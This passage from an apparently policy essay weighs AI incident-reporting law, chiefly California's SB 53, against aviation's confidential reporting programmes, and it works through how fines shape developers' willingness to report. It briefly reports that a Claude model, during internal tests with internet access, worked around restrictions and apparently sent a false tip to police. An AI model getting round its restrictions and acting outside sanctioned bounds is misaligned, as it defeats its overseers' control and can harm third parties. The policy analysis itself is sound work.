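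SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report this incident. The false tip caused no injury, and it would be hard to argue that it demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. Haiku 4.5 is also Anthropic's small model, so it may fall below the law's computing threshold. The EU exemption for unreleased models wouldn't have applied, because customers could already use Haiku 4.5, but the incident did no obvious harm in Europe.

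Anthropic therefore volunteered nearly everything the public knows about these cases. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the danger during those tests more reliably than an instruction to behave better would. But it doesn't show that Claude has stopped working around restrictions, and customers still give Claude internet access. No law required anyone outside Anthropic to confirm that the suspension was complete.

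### What aviation learned about confidential reports

Developers might report more if their reports could not be published or used in court. American aviation has had such an arrangement for half a century.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

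The FAA, the aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details, send out warnings about urgent dangers, and put the anonymous reports in a public database. NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has collected about two million reports.

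When a pilot reports an unintentional breach within ten days, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if it hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The time limit gives pilots a strong reason to report mistakes immediately.

The system is good at revealing dangers, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports may mean that people are making more mistakes or just that they are more willing to admit them.

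Like this system, SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but it lacks the features that led pilots to trust the system and let them learn from each other's reports. The law does not protect developers from penalties. The attorney general, who enforces it, can see the reports and share them with other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Other developers could use the details to prevent the same failure, but they get only a yearly summary.

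#### Secrecy, fines and candour

Whether keeping reports confidential makes companies more candid depends partly on the fine for not reporting. Suppose a public report would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and a confidential one would cost $1 million in staff time. If the developer doesn't report the incident, there is a 10% chance that it comes out anyway, and the developer then loses the $20 million and pays a fine.

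With California's maximum fine of $1 million, staying silent has an expected cost of 0.1 × $21 million, or $2.1 million, so the developer would file a confidential report but not a public one. With a fine of $600 million, the expected cost of silence rises to $62 million, and the developer would do better to report publicly. A law with small fines may therefore need to keep reports confidential to get any, while a law with large fines can require publication. But large fines also give a developer a reason not to look for incidents, since it can't report the ones it hasn't found.

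Public reports can also hurt the company that publishes them. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny. OpenAI published long accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and California now quotes its statements in a lawsuit. That may be fair, but lawyers at other developers have probably noticed that public statements can be used this way.

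Secrecy also prevents people outside from telling whether the authority receiving the reports is doing its job. An FAA programme lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose a violation themselves and carry out a remedy the agency accepts. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used this programme to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor who was too friendly with the airline let it keep flying the planes, which made about 1,450 more flights before Southwest inspected them. The public found out a year later because other FAA inspectors went to Congress. The FAA and Southwest eventually settled on a $7.5 million penalty.

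The airline programme is a closer model for AI developers than the one for pilots, because it covers companies and makes leniency depend on fixing the problem. The Southwest case suggests that a version for AI developers should also publish the number of open reports and require a second person to approve closing each one. Alongside the whistleblower protections in SB 53, developers' staff could have a separate reporting channel, modelled on NASA's and run by a body that can't punish anyone.

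A new law could also set a separate deadline for each audience. It would have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police within a day of finding the false tip, send a confidential account to an authority within a week, and include the case in a monthly public count. To avoid a fine, Anthropic would also have needed an outsider to try to reach a live website from its test environment and fail.
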